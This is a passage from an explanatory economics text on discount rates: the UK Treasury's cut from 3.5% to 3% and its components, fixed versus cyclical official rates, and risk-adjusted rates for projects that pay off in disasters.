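Sticky hurdle rates also change the effects of monetary policy. A temporary rise in the interest rate, central banks' usual instrument, reduces investment much less than in the standard model, which fits studies that find investment responds little to interest rates. Changes in the inflation target have a larger effect than in the standard model. If the central bank raises the target by 0.1 percentage points and keeps real interest rates unchanged, investment rises about four times as much.

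In the model, the best policy includes permanently changing the inflation target after temporary shocks. Fukui and colleagues doubt that a real central bank could do this without damaging its credibility. The result also warrants caution because the model lets firms revise their discount rates only at random moments. If managers keep these rates fixed for a reason, they might revise them more often once they realise the central bank is exploiting the delay.

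### Official discount rates

Governments also have to choose between a fixed discount rate and one that follows economic conditions. British officials appraise policies and projects using HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), which gives the rate. The Treasury updated its approach to discounting in October 2026, and according to the University of York (2026), the government has cut the main rate from 3.5% to 3%. The rate is real, so appraisers apply it to benefits measured without inflation.

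Both figures start from the Ramsey rule, which adds a growth term to pure time preference, so neither measures pure time preference alone. Growth matters because future people will probably be richer, so an extra unit of consumption will be worth less to them. The table compares the old rate with the calculation Freeman and Groom recommended.

| Component | Old rate | Recommended rate |
|---|---|---|
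| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Growth term | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Allowance for rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Adjustment after comparison with other evidence | none | +0.125% |
| Allowance for risk | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

In the growth term, the first number measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer, and the second is the expected growth of consumption per person. The allowance for rare disasters is negative because the possibility of a severe slump gives people a reason to save. The "other evidence" includes surveys, foreign guidelines and the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, which were around 2% in June 2026.

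Pure time preference is the same in both columns and does not depend on the state of the economy, so the cut from 3.5% to 3% does not mean that the British government has become more patient in the sense used for the household. The cut raises the present value of a benefit of 1 unit a year over 30 years from 18.4 to 19.6, an increase of 7%. It raises the present value of a single benefit 30 years away by 16%.

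Freeman and Groom also recommended lower rates for distant years: 2.5% for years 31 to 75, down from 3% in the old schedule, and 2.25% for years 76 to 125, down from 2.5%. They tried to derive the decline in rates from British consumption data since 1830 and found that ordinary fluctuations in growth were too small and too brief to produce it. Only lasting uncertainty about which growth path the economy is on had a strong effect. The running example shows the same contrast between states that switch and a discount factor drawn once.

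The British rate does not move with the business cycle. The government has committed to reviewing it every five years, and Freeman and Groom would bring a review forward only if growth forecasts changed substantially or real bond yields stayed negative for a sustained period. A recession that lasts two or three years could easily begin and end between reviews.

Rules elsewhere have also relied on fixed rates. In the United States, the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the federal guidance on analysing regulations, calls for calculations at both 3% and 7%. A 2023 revision replaced these with 2%, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to reinstate the 2003 version. The European Commission's rules for regional funding in 2014–2020 set 5% for poorer member states and 3% for the others. The 1992 version of the US Circular A-94 is a partial exception. It tied the rate for some internal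 government decisions, such as whether to lease or buy a building, to Treasury yields and updated it every year, but Treasury yields are not a direct measure of people's patience.

### Projects that pay off in bad times

Official rates sometimes depend on the state in which a project pays off, rather than the state in which the government approves it. After a 2013 review, France adopted guidance that set the rate at a riskless 2.5% plus a premium equal to 2% times a measure of how closely the project's benefits follow national income. A toll road that people use mostly in good times would get a higher rate, and a project whose benefits do not depend on the economy would get 2.5%.

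Freeman and Groom see a strong theoretical case for such adjustments, because ignoring them overstates the value of projects whose benefits come mainly in booms. They still recommend the same 1% allowance for nearly all British projects, because there is little good evidence on how public benefits move with the economy. They also understand that officials in countries with detailed schedules often do not use them, even when using them would lower their own department's rate.

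The standard 1% discount rate is itself a compromise. A model based on social welfare supports a rate of about 0.5%, and market returns suggest about 1.9% for the average public project. Most survey answers were closer to 1%.

Freeman and Groom propose their main exception for projects they call social insurance, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the largest terrorist attacks. These projects pay off mostly in disasters, when people are poorer and an extra unit of benefit is worth more to them. They recommend a rate of 1.5% for these projects, which would make an expected benefit 30 years away worth 55% more than at 3%. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

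The low rate for social insurance is compatible with the household's high rate in recessions. The first reflects how much people need an extra unit in a disaster, and the second reflects how much weight they give to the years after it. In the relief fund example, these two effects work in opposite directions, and need was the stronger one once consumption fell by 10%. A government that believes both effects are real should include both in its appraisals.

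### Should official rates follow the cycle?

One argument for a fixed rate is that it makes projects comparable. In the running example, a government that discounts period by period would approve a barrier costing 20 during an expansion and reject an equally useful one costing 18 during a recession, which the towns concerned would find hard to accept. Freeman and Groom also want comparability, so they argue that departments should use the same rates except where projects differ in risk or in the timing of their benefits.

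A fixed rate is also harder to manipulate. If the rate varied with the economy, a minister who wanted a particular project could argue about the state of the economy, because nobody knows for certain that a recession has begun until some time afterwards, or could choose when to submit the project. Freeman and Groom even recommend that appraisers stop testing their results at alternative rates, so that each combination of risk and timing has a single official answer. The drawback is that decision-makers will not see how much a result depends on a rate that nobody can measure exactly. A fixed rate also does not keep politics out altogether. Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reported that the Treasury presented its cut to the rate as part of a plan to raise investment, although an independent review had recommended the cut.

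The case for a state-dependent rate is that a fixed rate misvalues projects if patience varies and the government wants to respect that variation. If the government always values the barrier at 19.4, it loses at most 1.5 by building one in a recession and at most 1.0 by rejecting one in an expansion, leaving aside the value of waiting. If it instead applies today's rate to every future year, it may pay 32 for a barrier worth 20.4. A fixed rate is therefore safer than a state-dependent rate that officials apply carelessly, and only slightly worse than one they apply correctly.

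A government could reduce the remaining loss by publishing one schedule for expansions and another for recessions, each with a separate rate for every horizon. The two schedules would differ considerably over the first few years and hardly at all after thirty years. Using both would change few decisions about flood barriers but many about projects that pay off quickly, and it would often affect when a project starts.

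The objection is that this could lead the government to postpone public works during recessions, when workers are idle and construction is cheap. The appraisal should also include the lower cost, and in the earlier example a saving of 10% was enough to reverse the decision. But an official who raised the discount rate without lowering the cost estimate would cut investment at the worst time.

It is also unclear whether the rate should rise or fall in a recession. For the household that is more patient in recessions, with factors of 0.95 and 1.03, the barrier is worth 34.4 in an expansion and 39.8 in a recession. If the barrier costs 37, a government with those factors should approve it in a recession but not in an expansion. Researchers disagree about whether hard times make people more or less patient, so a government that adjusts its rate to the cycle could be adjusting it the wrong way.
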